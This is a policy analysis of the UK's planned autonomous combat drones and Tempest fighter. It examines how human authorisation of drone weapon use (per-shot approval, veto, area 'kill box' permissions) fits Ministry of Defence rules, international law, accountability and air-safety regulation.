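Brontanax's planned missions are electronic warfare, precision strikes on ground targets and combat with other aircraft. BAE says the aircraft's weapons bay is compatible with every weapon now in RAF service. Inside Unmanned Systems' *BAE Bets on Sovereignty, Unveils Brontanax Loyal Wingman to British Military* makes an exception for Storm Shadow, a cruise missile five metres long. The bay could still carry Meteor and Brimstone, which can already search an area for vehicles by itself.

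BAE and the government describe the aircraft's status differently. In Breaking Defense's *BAE unveils Brontanax, a UK-designed CCA drone*, Streeting promises to adopt it as "our operational concept demonstrator", while a BAE director says "This is not a demonstrator" and describes the design as ready for production. Both have an interest in how they describe it, because the ministry has not yet held its competition and BAE wants to win it.

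Brontanax is due to make its first flight in 2027, though trade reports differ on whether that will be in the second quarter or the second half. BAE then hopes to fly it with RAF Typhoons in a NATO exercise. The prototype has an American engine from Williams International. The government promised a "sovereign" engine in its plan, and BAE had expected Rolls-Royce to supply it, but the two companies reportedly fell out over the price in August 2026.

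BAE's aircraft will have "goal-based autonomy", which presumably means that a person gives it an aim and it works out how to achieve it. A Typhoon pilot or a mission commander on the ground can operate it. At the unveiling, BAE gave no details of the autonomy system or of how far the drone could perform missions without human control, according to TWZ's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK’s Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026).

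In a project named Hera, BAE and the British company QinetiQ linked a simulated Typhoon, flown by a pilot, to a swarm of target drones and a small cargo drone, using the military's existing data links. The simulation tested whether the aircraft could exchange data and whether the pilot could direct the drones, but not whether the drones would attack the right targets. Janes reported that the companies expected to follow it with flight trials in 2026.

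### Project Vanquish

The Royal Navy wants similar aircraft for its two carriers. In October 2025 it approached industry about Project Vanquish, a plan to demonstrate an autonomous jet on a carrier before the end of 2027. The ships have no catapults, so the jet must take off and land in a short distance.

In the investment plan, the UK Government describes Vanquish as "early trials of jet-powered drones to work alongside the F-35B force". The F-35B is the version of the F-35 that flies from the carriers. The plan lists Vanquish with Pantheon, a wider effort to mix crewed and uncrewed aircraft on the ships, which is to receive almost £240 million. The description of Vanquish does not mention weapons, and a drone could complete a take-off and landing trial unarmed. But the government expects collaborative combat aircraft to reinforce the navy's F-35Bs in the 2030s.

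Vanquish and Storm Fighter may end up using the same aircraft. Navy and RAF staff are working together on the collaborative combat aircraft programme, and BAE says it could adapt Brontanax for carriers by adding an arrestor hook and stronger landing gear. A shared aircraft would probably use the same software in both services, so a decision about its autonomy for one service could also determine its autonomy for the other.

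### Tempest, and why the drones should come first

Pollard (2024), in *Global Combat Air Programme*, told Parliament that Tempest's designers were planning for it "to be crewed when it comes into service", and that the programme would also help Britain develop advanced uncrewed aircraft.

The investment plan gives GCAP £8.6 billion over four years, nearly 29 times as much as it gives the Storm Fighter drones. Jennings (2026) reports in *UK DIP 2026* that this covers the full design and development phase. In July 2026 Edgewing, a joint venture between BAE, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company, won a contract worth £4.6 billion. The first Tempest demonstrator, a crewed jet, should fly in late 2027, according to The Aviationist's *The UK's £298B Defence Investment Plan At A Glance* (2026). The first Storm Fighter demonstrator may fly within months of it.

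Britain, Italy and Japan have aimed to bring the finished Tempest fighter into service in 2035. If both programmes keep to their dates, the drones will arrive about five years earlier. Drones of this size are quicker to develop, partly because they need no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and partly because the RAF can accept more risk with an uncrewed aircraft.

The RAF also has reasons not to wait. The government says NATO is warning that Russia could be ready to attack the alliance by the end of the decade. Britain will have only Typhoons and F-35s to send. Axios reported that the head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Harv Smyth, told the July conference that crewed aircraft alone could no longer cope with such a crowded battle. Typhoon is not stealthy, so it benefits greatly from a partner that can fly closer to the enemy. The government is spending £1.1 billion to keep Typhoon flying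 into the 2040s.

BAE intends to apply what it learns with Typhoon to Tempest. RAF crews have flown armed drones from ground stations for years, but the first British pilot to command one in combat from a fighter's cockpit will probably be in a Typhoon. The Typhoon was designed decades before anyone expected its pilot to manage other aircraft. Most RAF Typhoons have one seat, whereas several other countries plan to put a second person in the fighter to control the drones. The habits and permissions the RAF develops for its single-seat crews will be the starting point for Tempest.

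### Who would authorise an attack?

The table gives the public position on each current project. "Not published" means the ministry has given no public account, though it may have made a decision.

| Aircraft | Main mission | Armed? | What it would do by itself | Who would authorise force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StormShroud | Jamming radars | No | Operate and jam at long range; details secret | No weapons to authorise |
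| Storm Fighter | Air combat first, other roles later | Yes, as planned | Still under study | Not published |
| Brontanax | Air combat, strikes and electronic warfare | Designed to be | "Goal-based autonomy"; details not published | BAE promises human control but names no one |
| Vanquish | Flying from carriers with F-35Bs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed beyond autonomous flight | Not published |
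| Tempest | Crewed fighter that will work with drones | Yes, as planned | Not published | Presumably its pilot, for its own weapons |

In the investment plan's chapters on air power and AI, the UK Government calls the drones "autonomous fighter jets" and lists them among the programmes that will use AI, but does not describe how one would receive permission to fire. It also promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use. The rules could therefore change before Storm Fighter enters service.

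UK Defence Journal, describing such drones in general, writes that a pilot in a crewed aircraft "retains overall control of the mission". This is the outlet's own wording, not a commitment from the ministry. A pilot can control a mission without approving each shot, as a squadron commander does.

BAE has gone further than the ministry by saying, on its web page *Collaborative combat aircraft*, that these aircraft will operate with "meaningful human command and control retained throughout". This wording closely resembles the standard in JSP 936, but BAE does not define it there either.

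The best clue to BAE's plans is a simulation it described to journalists the day before it unveiled Brontanax. *Typhoons Paired With CCA Fighter Drones Armed With Meteor Missiles Eyed By UK* (Newdick, 2026) describes the scenario, in which two Typhoons and four drones defended an area off the east coast of Scotland. Before the enemy aircraft arrived, a Typhoon pilot drew a "kill box", a marked block of airspace, on the cockpit display and pressed a button to activate it. Andrew Mallery-Blythe, a former RAF pilot who now works on Typhoon for BAE, said this authorised the drones to "engage anything that enters that kill box". The drones then began firing Meteor missiles.

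The Typhoons were about 114 miles from the enemy, and the drones were less than half as far away. The military appeal is that the drones could shoot while the pilots stayed out of reach. BAE also wanted to limit the pilots' workload. Mallery-Blythe said controlling each drone closely would be far too much for one person, so the company is looking for simple commands that a pilot can give without letting go of the throttle and stick.

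In this scenario the pilot authorises attacks in an area, and the drones decide which aircraft to shoot at and when. "Anything" was probably shorthand, since no air force would want its drones to shoot down an airliner or a returning F-35 that had strayed into the box. A real system would therefore need some way to identify what entered. Newdick does not report how it would do this, or whether the pilot could cancel the permission once the drones had started firing.

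The kill box is BAE's idea, shown in a simulator, and the RAF has not said that it would fight this way. It still matters because BAE built the aircraft that the RAF plans to fly in 2027 and knows its customer well. If BAE believes the kill box meets its own promise of "meaningful" human control "throughout", it must think a pilot can exercise that control by marking out an area before any target appears.

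## How would the rules govern a weapon fired by a drone flying with a Tempest?

There is no published rule on who may fire a drone's weapon, so this section applies the Ministry of Defence's general rules to a hypothetical mission. The conclusions below are inferences, and officials might reach different ones.

Suppose that in the late 2030s a Tempest patrols over the North Sea with four armed drones. Four unidentified jets approach, and each drone detects one of them 100 kilometres away. The drones have to fire or turn away before the jets come within 40 kilometres, where the jets could easily hit them. A civil air route runs nearby. A British F-35 is also flying home with a broken transponder, the device that replies when friendly forces ask an aircraft to identify itself. The data link between the Tempest and its drones works throughout, so this example doesn't cover what a drone may do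 when it loses contact.

Each drone and the jet ahead of it approach each other at 600 metres a second, so they cover the 60 kilometres between detection and the last chance to fire in 100 seconds. In that time, a person or a computer has to decide whether the jet is hostile and whether to shoot it down.

### The steps of an attack

The Cove gives the usual military sequence for an attack as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step combines several decisions, including identifying a target and selecting it, which the 2022 policy statement treats as separate acts. A more detailed division has seven steps.

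| Step | What it involves | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Detecting an object | The drone's radar, the Tempest, a ship or another aircraft |
| Identifying | Working out what the object is | Software on the drone, the pilot or a controller on the ground |
| Selecting | Choosing which object to attack, and with which drone | Software, the pilot or a controller |
| Authorising | Giving permission to use force | The pilot, a controller or a commander, possibly hours earlier |
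| Releasing | Launching the missile | The drone, on a person's order or under a permission it already has |
| Guiding | Steering the missile to the target | The missile's own sensor, with updates from an aircraft |
| Assessing | Checking what the missile hit and whether to fire again | The drone's sensors, the pilot or analysts |

Machines already do most of the work of finding targets and guiding weapons for crewed fighters, and few people object. The dispute is about the steps in between. Ekelhof (2018) observed that discussions of human control usually concentrate on the operator and the weapon at the moment of use. This focus can miss earlier steps, because software may have identified the jet and selected it as a target before a pilot sees a request to fire.

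Software cannot authorise an attack in the legal sense and can only act on a person's permission. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) argued that a machine need not make legal assessments, such as whether a target is a military objective. That is reasonable as long as a person makes them. The key questions are when that person gives permission and how much they know at the time.

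Permission for one shot should not automatically cover another. If a drone wrongly classifies a hit as a miss, it might fire again, and a rescue helicopter may have arrived by then.

### The pilot approves each shot

Suppose each drone identifies its jet as hostile, recommends a shot and waits. It fires only if the pilot says yes.

The 2022 policy statement allows the drone to fire because a person supervises the weapon live and makes the final decision before release. Human authorisation is also established practice. In 2022 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported that, apart from a few disputed cases, uncrewed offensive weapons did not make firing decisions without it.

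Under JSP 936, though, the pilot's approval has to amount to meaningful human control, and that takes time. If all four requests arrive together and the pilot deals with them one by one, each gets 25 of the 100 seconds. The Cove describes a hypothetical scenario in which an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a single AI-recommended strike. The legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds, which is more than the Tempest pilot would have for each entire decision.

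The recommendation in The Cove's scenario has a confidence score of 0.94. Suppose the drones' software gives its recommendation for each of the four jets that score, and the score is accurate, so that six in every 100 such recommendations are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four recommendations are right is 0.94⁴, or about 78%. The pilot would have about a 22% chance of facing at least one wrong recommendation, and 100 seconds to find it.

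Because the link works, the RAF could ease the pressure by having a controller on the ground take two of the requests. Each person would then have 50 seconds per shot.

Extra time does not help a person much if the information they receive is wrong. The legal scholar Breeze (2023) warned in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* that a person "in the loop" may receive information that an algorithm has already filtered. Breeze gave two examples of people relying too much on such systems. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down an RAF Tornado, killing both crew.

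The Vincennes is not a clear example, because the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. But a person gave the order to fire, about seven minutes after the airliner took off, so human approval did not prevent the passengers' deaths.

The returning F-35 could cause a similar mistake. Suppose the drone detects a fast jet that does not answer when asked to identify itself, and classes it as hostile. A pilot who sees only the drone's picture will probably agree, but might not if they could also see that an F-35 was due home on that heading. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 recommends that teams identify other sources of information where AI gives an operator "advice", but, like the expert check on risky decisions, this is not mandatory.

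To satisfy JSP 936, the project team would have to show that pilots refuse bad requests to fire under realistic conditions. A simulator test would need to present several requests at once, including some to fire on friendly or civilian aircraft. The directive calls for training on unusual cases that strain both the human and the AI, so that users learn how far to trust the system.

An Article 36 review would be fairly simple if the missile had already passed one for use on a Typhoon. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the drone's identification software creates a new means or method of warfare, which it probably does because the pilot relies on it to tell a fighter from an airliner. The rules of engagement would then have to specify what proof of hostility a pilot needs for a jet that nobody has seen, and whether one drone's radar can provide it. They would also have to specify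 whether the Tempest pilot or someone else has authority over weapons on other aircraft.

### The drone announces a shot and the pilot may stop it

Under a veto, the drone signals that it is about to fire and does so unless the pilot intervenes, so the pilot's silence counts as permission. This arrangement also fits the ministry's phrase "some form of real-time human supervision".

If the drones announce their shots as soon as they detect the jets, the pilot still has 25 seconds to check each one. But if the pilot checks three jets and runs out of time for the fourth, a drone that needs approval will hold its fire, and the RAF may lose the drone. If the pilot has only a veto, the drone will fire at an aircraft that nobody has checked.

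The ICRC (2019) argued that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. In this mission the data link provides the mechanism, but for the fourth jet the pilot lacks both the time and the awareness. The veto would count as live supervision under the 2022 wording, but would probably fall short of the meaningful human control that JSP 936 requires.

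There is also evidence that people supervise badly when they have little to do. Watts told the Lords committee that operators of air-defence systems had changed from active controllers into passive supervisors. They sometimes appeared to have lost track of the situation and of how the system chose its targets.

A project team would need to measure how many wrong shots pilots stop. Suppose the drones announce 1,000 shots in a simulator, ten of them at the wrong aircraft, and pilots veto seven of the ten. Three of the wrong shots would still be fired. Better software or better supervision could reduce that number, but the team could not assume that software errors and pilot errors are independent. The pilot may misidentify a jet without a working transponder for the same reason the software does. The tests would therefore need difficult cases, not just many easy ones.

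The Article 36 review would be harder too. Since the drone can fire when the pilot does nothing, reviewers would have to judge how well it tells targets apart on its own. If it does this poorly, they would need strong evidence that pilots use the veto in time. The rules of engagement would have to specify whether silence can count as authorisation. They might allow this far out at sea and require approval near the air route.

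Breeze suggested a useful default for defensive systems. In cases of doubt, an autonomous weapon could risk its own destruction instead of a human life. The RAF is well placed to adopt this rule because it wants drones that it is willing to lose. The rule is riskier when the drone is protecting a crewed aircraft, because a hostile jet that survives may then attack the Tempest.

The two safeguards can also work together. Watts described the Switchblade 300, a small flying bomb that Britain has ordered. Its manufacturer says the operator must approve a strike and can still "wave off" the attack if, for example, a civilian appears. A Storm Fighter could likewise need approval before releasing a missile, and the attack could still be cancelled afterwards if the missile can receive new instructions.

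### A commander authorises an area and a time

Under an area permission, a person authorises the attack before the drone has found a target. A commander might allow the four drones to shoot down hostile fighters inside a box 40 kilometres wide for the next ten minutes. The drones would then choose which jets to attack and when to fire. This is close to the "kill box" that BAE demonstrated in its simulator.

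The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement does not rule this out, because it accepts "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry accepted control without live supervision because a person may be too slow, but that reason is weaker here, since the link works and the pilot has 100 seconds. The ministry also wrote in the statement that AI can provide great speed and accuracy without taking over "problematic levels of discretion or judgement". It could still argue that one pilot cannot examine four jets properly, and that a careful decision made in advance is better than four rushed ones.

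That argument has some merit. A commander with an hour to prepare could consult a lawyer, study the air routes and ask the authorities to close the airspace, none of which a pilot could do in 25 seconds. But an area that is clear when the commander authorises the attack may not stay clear.

An airliner flying at 250 metres a second crosses the 40-kilometre box in 160 seconds. It covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so it could be more than 100 kilometres away when the permission begins and still enter the box, cross it and leave before the permission ends. To be sure that no airliner will enter, somebody has to check everything within 150 kilometres of the box's edges. If the box is square, that is about 96,000 square kilometres, or 60 times the area of the box.

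A short time limit on the permission protects airliners far more than a small box does. Cutting the permission to two minutes reduces the search area to about 9,200 square kilometres, while halving the width of the box reduces it only to about 83,000.

British forces already use kill boxes. *UK Air Power*, the Ministry of Defence's doctrine for air operations, says that aircraft may attack "targets of opportunity" on land when nobody knows the enemy's exact position, and lists "kill box interdiction" and armed reconnaissance as ways to do this. A crew on such a mission receives permission for an area, much as the drones would, but then looks at each target and can decide not to attack. The doctrine is therefore a precedent for authorising attacks within an area, but a poor one for letting software apply that permission to individual targets.

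The same doctrine may even rule out the drones. Watts quotes the edition updated in November 2022 as saying that Britain "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems, and has no intention of developing them". The 2022 policy statement makes a similar pledge, but only about "fully autonomous" weapons. A drone that picks its own targets within a permitted area fits the description of an autonomous system in JSP 936. So either the promise about aircraft forbids area permissions for drones, or "autonomous" still has its old, very narrow meaning in air doctrine. The government now calls the planned aircraft "autonomous fighter jets", so it ought to clarify or withdraw the promise.

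#### What the law asks of the person who draws the box

The duty to take precautions means doing "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. Breeze explains that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and argues that states now have to use all the information available to them, before and during an attack. On that view, a working data link increases the commander's duties. If a drone's radar shows an airliner turning towards the box and somebody could cancel the permission with one message, it is hard to argue that a commander who ignored the radar picture took every feasible precaution. If the link were jammed, the commander might have no way of knowing about the airliner.

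Lawyers would also have to settle what counts as one attack. If the attack is the whole ten-minute operation, the commander can weigh its military advantage against the expected civilian harm once, at the start. If each missile is a separate attack, somebody has to make that judgement up to four times. The broader view has some support in the declaration Britain made when it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, which says that military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts. But the declaration concerns only how to count the advantage, and does not remove the duty to verify each target or to stop when a target turns out to be civilian.

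Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticised as too permissive the idea that commanders exercise meaningful human control through planning alone, which they associated with the Dutch government. This criticism applies directly to letting a drone attack within an approved area without supervision. They also objected to a single formula for every weapon and use, since most such formulas are either too loose or too strict. That objection helps the British case, because "context-appropriate" at least allows the required control to vary.

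#### What the ministry would have to prove

An area permission would place the heaviest burden of evidence on the project team, because no person checks the software's choice before the missile leaves. The tests would have to cover:

- airliners that stray from their routes
- friendly aircraft with broken transponders
- enemy fighters that imitate an airliner's speed and height.

JSP 936 says that risk analyses should include an adversary's predictable behaviour. For example, an enemy who learned that the drones do not attack airliners would have a strong reason to make its own aircraft fly like them.

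The team must also consider how several AI systems interact. Two drones might fire at the same jet and leave another alone, or each might treat the other's attack as evidence that a target is hostile. Testing one drone by itself would not reveal either fault.

The Article 36 reviewers would probably conclude that the weapon was lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, so the review's value would depend on the conditions they attached. They might limit the drones to airspace closed to civil traffic, set a maximum time and require a means of cancelling. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed strengthening national weapon reviews so that they could assess a weapon's capacity for meaningful human control, which Britain could do without signing a treaty.

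A cautious pilot can feel unsure about a jet, but the drone's software needs a numerical threshold below which it treats the jet as doubtful and holds its fire. The law does not supply that number. Breeze notes that humanitarian law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt but sets no standard for the quality or quantity of intelligence. The rules of engagement would have to turn "everything feasible" into a required level of confidence, perhaps with confirmation from a second sensor. They would also have to specify who may activate a box, how long it may last and who must watch it.

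A two-minute permission to fire in closed airspace would probably meet the British standard if a controller were watching and able to cancel it. A ten-minute permission beside a busy air route, with nobody watching, probably would not, even though the commander has set limits in both cases. The ministry has not published a numerical threshold between the two.

### Fighters, ground targets and incoming missiles

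Whether the same arrangement is sensible or reckless depends on the target. In air combat, the drones look for a small number of large metal objects in a mostly empty sky. Civil aircraft usually broadcast their identity and follow known routes. The main dangers are mistakenly attacking a civilian aircraft in the wrong place or a friendly one that does not identify itself. A person with access to flight plans can catch many of those mistakes.

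Attacks on the ground involve far more clutter. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note it has since withdrawn, gave a tank in an uncluttered area as a simple case for recognition software and a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic as a difficult one. Recognition has improved since 2011, but even a drone that recognises the right vehicle cannot judge whether destroying it would justify killing people in the queue.

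People on the ground also move less predictably than airliners. A lorry travelling at 20 metres a second covers 12 kilometres in ten minutes, and families on foot may not show up on radar at all. The argument for human approval is therefore stronger. There is often more time for it too, since a radar or a bridge doesn't close on the drone at 300 metres a second, but mobile launchers are an exception. *UK Air Power* warns that immediate attacks on mobile targets may leave less time for planning and coordination.

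The danger continues after a weapon is released. In 1999 a NATO aircrew attacked a railway bridge in Serbia and hit a passenger train that was crossing it. Breeze suggests that an automated system might have saved the train, if it had been able to apply the duty to cancel an attack and had the authority to intervene. This is a good argument for letting software stop an attack but not for letting it start one, and a drone could be given only the power to stop.

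The case for letting a drone fire without approval is strongest against an incoming missile because, as in the ministry's example of a ship under attack, there is little time to respond. At a closing speed of 1,200 metres a second, a missile detected 12 kilometres away arrives in ten seconds. If a drone carried small interceptors, its commander could reasonably authorise it in advance to destroy any missile heading for the Tempest.

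Even this permission needs narrow limits. The Patriot system that destroyed the RAF Tornado in 2003 had classed the aircraft as an incoming missile. The drone's software would have to distinguish aircraft from missiles by speed, size and course, and hold its fire unless the measurements clearly fitted a missile. The ministry would also need to keep "defence" from expanding to include attacks on the aircraft that launched the missile, because that aircraft has people in it and attacking it is a separate decision.

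### Do Brimstone and Phalanx set a precedent?

Britain already accepts weapons that choose a target after a person has activated or launched them. If a Brimstone missile may search an area for vehicles and a Phalanx gun may fire at missiles by itself, the RAF could argue that a drone may do both.

The comparison with Phalanx works for self-defence. The gun can reportedly track six targets at once, according to Watts, but it protects only the space close to the ship. A drone that destroyed missiles approaching the Tempest would do much the same job, although it would move through airspace that the Tempest's crew knew less well. The precedent does not extend to a drone that searches for enemy fighters.

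Brimstone is a closer match, because it can attack vehicles with people inside. But it searches only briefly. A missile that flies 20 kilometres at 400 metres a second is in the air for 50 seconds. A drone that searches for two hours is searching for 144 times as long, and in that time civilians can arrive, soldiers can surrender and the commander's information can go out of date. The drone may also carry several missiles, so one mistaken permission could lead to several wrong attacks.

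The commander's knowledge also differs. A crew that fires Brimstone at a column of tanks already knows the column is there, and the missile only selects which tank to hit. The American directive on autonomous weapons uses a similar idea when, as Watts explains, it calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of them. A commander who sends a drone to find any radar in a valley has no specific group in mind, and there may be no radar there. Brimstone is therefore a good precedent for a drone sent against a known group of targets, but a weak one for an open-ended search.

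A reusable drone is easier to control than a missile in one respect. Once Brimstone is in flight, it has to hit something or come down, while a drone can use its sensors again from another angle, refer the decision to the pilot, or fly home with its weapons unused. Two hours in the air could lead to better decisions if the RAF designs the drone to use those options, but they create more chances for error if it gives the drone standing permission to fire.

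Watts also warned that air-defence systems have already shaped what people consider an appropriate level of human control. The Patriot was in service for years before it shot down the Tornado, so a system's long service does not prove that human control over it was good.

### Who answers for a wrong shot?

If a British drone shot down an airliner, Britain would be responsible under international law, because Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces. It might have to pay compensation even if no individual had committed a crime.

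Finding an individual to blame is harder, and depends on how the RAF had arranged the attack.

| Arrangement | Whose conduct an inquiry would examine | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot approves each shot | The pilot who said yes | Whether the time and the display gave the pilot a fair chance to refuse |
| Pilot may veto | The pilot who stayed silent, and whoever let silence count as permission | Whether the pilot saw the warning and could have acted on it |
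| Commander authorises an area | The commander who set the limits, and anyone assigned to watch | Whether they checked the traffic outside the box and could have cancelled |

A war-crimes conviction would still generally require proof of intent or knowledge. But the Armed Forces Act 2006, which governs British service personnel, makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. A pilot who approved a shot without looking at the screen could face that charge, as could a commander who drew the box across an open air route without checking it.

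The Cove bases a commander's accountability for AI-recommended strikes on Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, which deal with superiors who fail to prevent or punish breaches by their subordinates. Those articles fit a drone badly because a drone is a weapon and cannot commit a crime that its commander failed to prevent. It makes more sense to judge the commander for the decision to use the drone in a particular place and under particular limits.

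Engineers could also be at fault. In its 2011 doctrine note, the ministry asked whether a programmer is guilty of a war crime "if a system error leads to an illegal act", and where the intent would come from, but did not answer. In most cases there would be no criminal intent, so a court would have little basis to convict, though the ministry could still investigate the supplier and withdraw the software.

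JSP 936 deliberately spreads responsibility, stating that the behaviour of an AI system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". *It Takes a Village* (2020) likewise treats an autonomous weapon as a shared responsibility. Sharing responsibility is fairer to a pilot who had 25 seconds and a misleading picture, but there is a risk that the pilot blames the software, the engineers blame the commander's choice of area, and the commander points to a successful legal review. JSP 936 partly guards against this by requiring the team to state who is ultimately accountable in each agreed context of use.

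For the Tempest mission, that statement would have to name who makes each decision in the attack sequence, including the decision to switch from approval to a veto or an area permission. The RAF would also need a record of every shot. The Cove proposes that units record the AI model, its confidence score and the evidence that people used to check it. For a drone, the record should also show what appeared on the pilot's display and for how long. An inquiry would need this to determine whether the pilot was careless or had no time to decide.

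## What may the drone do on its own when it flies, jams or loses contact?

An armed drone on a two-hour patrol might spend only a few minutes on an attack. For the rest of the flight it has to steer, avoid missiles, search, share sensor data and perhaps jam radars or draw enemy fire. The 2022 rule on human involvement covers only attacks, so it does not govern most of these tasks.

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence goes further and requires meaningful human control over the operation of any autonomous system, armed or not. The control can be looser for flying than for firing, though, because a drone can usually correct a wrong turn but nobody can undo a missile strike. The ministry accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable.

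### Flying and avoiding threats

The Military Aviation Authority, a separate regulator within the ministry, oversees air safety. Its *RA 1600* puts every military drone in the Open, Specific or Certified category, depending on the danger it poses to people on the ground and in other aircraft. A jet the size of Brontanax is far too heavy for the Open category. Drones in the other two categories may carry weapons, fly in swarms and operate autonomously, although arming a drone in the Specific category requires a special clearance.

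The Military Aviation Authority seems to have become more relaxed about autonomy. In the previous edition of its *RA 1600*, automatic or autonomous systems were among the features that could put a drone in the Certified category, which has the most demanding rules. The current edition lists autonomy as an option in every category.

The regulator also defines "autonomous" differently from JSP 936. Under its rules, an operation is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene, leaving aside emergency procedures. A drone that follows a stored route in radio silence is therefore autonomous to the regulator but only automated under JSP 936. If the drone instead picks its own route while a pilot watches and can overrule it, it is autonomous only under JSP 936.

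Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 2320*, the pilot or commander should be able to intervene immediately during automated flight. Where that is impossible, standing orders should set out extra precautions. In British territorial airspace, a drone beyond its pilot's sight must either carry approved equipment for detecting and avoiding other aircraft or fly in reserved or controlled airspace. Outside territorial airspace, such as on a patrol far out over the North Sea, drones fly with "due regard", as the Authority clarified in *Operating Uncrewed Air Systems Outside of UK Territorial Airspace* (2026). This means that the military operator takes responsibility for keeping clear of civil aircraft.

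JSP 936 gives route planning as an example of a task where a team may be able to justify using AI by arguing that the software's routes are no riskier than those of the human planner it replaces. The example doesn't authorise AI route planning, and the argument depends on which risks the team counts. Software instructed only to avoid enemy radars might choose a route over a town, which could be the safest route for the drone but would endanger the people below if its engine failed.

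The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that AI affecting an aircraft's flight path use models that stay fixed once training ends. It also suggests safety monitors, conventional programs that keep the whole system within bounds. For example, AI might choose how a drone moves in formation with a Typhoon, while a monitor rejects any command that would bring the two within 200 metres of each other. Engineers can test the monitor thoroughly even if they cannot explain the AI. They would struggle to write such a check for an attack, because software cannot measure whether an aircraft is hostile the way it measures distance.

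These are only recommendations. Regulatory notices of this kind "do not constitute Regulatory requirements", according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014) page.

A pilot has no time to approve each turn when a drone is avoiding a missile, so the drone has to manoeuvre by itself. Its best escape might be a turn towards the Typhoon, which the monitor would block. Engineers have to decide in advance which program takes priority, and for a drone that the RAF is willing to lose, it should be the monitor.

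### Searching and dividing the work

The RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* lists a "self-healing mass sensor network" among its requirements, meaning a group of drones that keeps collecting information after losing some of its members. Mistakes can spread through the network even when the drones are only searching and sharing data, not attacking. JSP 936 requires teams to consider "cascaded failures", in which a fault in one system causes faults in others.

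Suppose each drone's software misidentifies one jet in ten. If two drones identify the same jet independently, both will be wrong about one time in 100. If the second drone only repeats the first one's identification, both will be wrong one time in ten, but the pilot will still see two matching reports. Marking each report with the sensor that produced it would let the pilot see whether the second drone had confirmed the first one's identification or only repeated it.

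Dividing tasks among drones is also harmless unless one of the tasks is an attack. Software that sends one drone to scout and another to relay messages is managing the formation. If it assigns a drone to destroy a particular radar, it has selected a target, and the 2022 rule applies.

The RAF wants its drones to restore lost abilities within the group. If a pilot approves one drone's attack on a radar and the enemy shoots that drone down, a second drone with the same type of missile could take over. It would arrive later and from another direction, and might fire over different houses. When the context of use changes, JSP 936 requires the team to re-examine how people exercise control, which is a reason to ask the pilot again. Neither JSP 936 nor the RAF's strategy says whether the approval can pass from one drone to another.

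### Decoys

The law of war expressly allows decoys, so a drone can draw enemy fire without a person approving each manoeuvre. But Additional Protocol I prohibits perfidy, which includes posing as a civilian aircraft in order to get close and kill. A project team should therefore prevent the software from transmitting an airliner's identification codes, even if doing so works well in training.

The protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks. Missiles fired at a decoy fall back to the ground, so a commander should keep the drone from drawing fire over a town. People can set this geographic limit before take-off.

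### Is jamming an attack?

StormShroud can "blind enemy radars", according to the Royal Air Force, but it doesn't destroy anything. If jamming counts as an attack, a drone that finds, chooses and jams radars by itself arguably falls under the 2022 rule. Otherwise, the drone has to meet only the looser requirement in JSP 936.

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Jamming a radar is not violence in any ordinary sense if the radar works normally again when the jamming stops. Britain said in a 2021 statement that a cyber operation could be an attack if its effects were the same as, or similar to, those of physical force. By that test, routine jamming of a military radar is not an attack, but jamming expected to make an airliner crash could be.

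Military terms blur the distinction between jammers and weapons. The RAF's definition of suppressing air defences covers both destroying and temporarily disrupting them, so a missile and a jammer can carry out the same mission. The air-safety regulator asks for details of an armed drone's weapons and any "other effectors intended to alter target properties". A jammer powerful enough to burn out a receiver might count as such an effector.

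Jamming would not normally be a "kinetic effect" under JSP 936, so StormShroud's AI would get special attention only if the ministry considered its use "novel and contentious".

Jamming can still get people killed. It often clears the way for an air strike, although whoever orders the strike has to judge its lawfulness separately. The side effects are harder to foresee. Some radars serve both air defence and civil air traffic control, so jamming them could disrupt civilian flights. Defenders who have lost their radar picture may also fire at the wrong aircraft. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators blamed a misaligned radar and a failure to reach the command centre, not jamming, but jamming could cause similar confusion.

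It is therefore reasonable to let a drone decide when to jam a radar that people have already identified as purely military. A person should decide beforehand whether the drone may jam a radar with civilian uses, and for how long.

### How a drone loses contact

A jammer can also cut its own side's radio links, so the air-safety regulator expects operators to manage the frequencies their drones use. Enemy jamming, equipment faults and the curvature of the Earth can break a link too. Two aircraft flying at heights of h₁ and h₂ metres can be at most about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres apart for direct radio contact.

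Direct contact is just possible at the 500 miles (805 kilometres) that Streeting described if both aircraft fly at 10,000 metres, where the limit is 824 kilometres. If the drone descends to 1,000 metres to look at something, the limit falls to about 540 kilometres. The pilot would then need a satellite or another aircraft to relay messages, even without enemy jamming.

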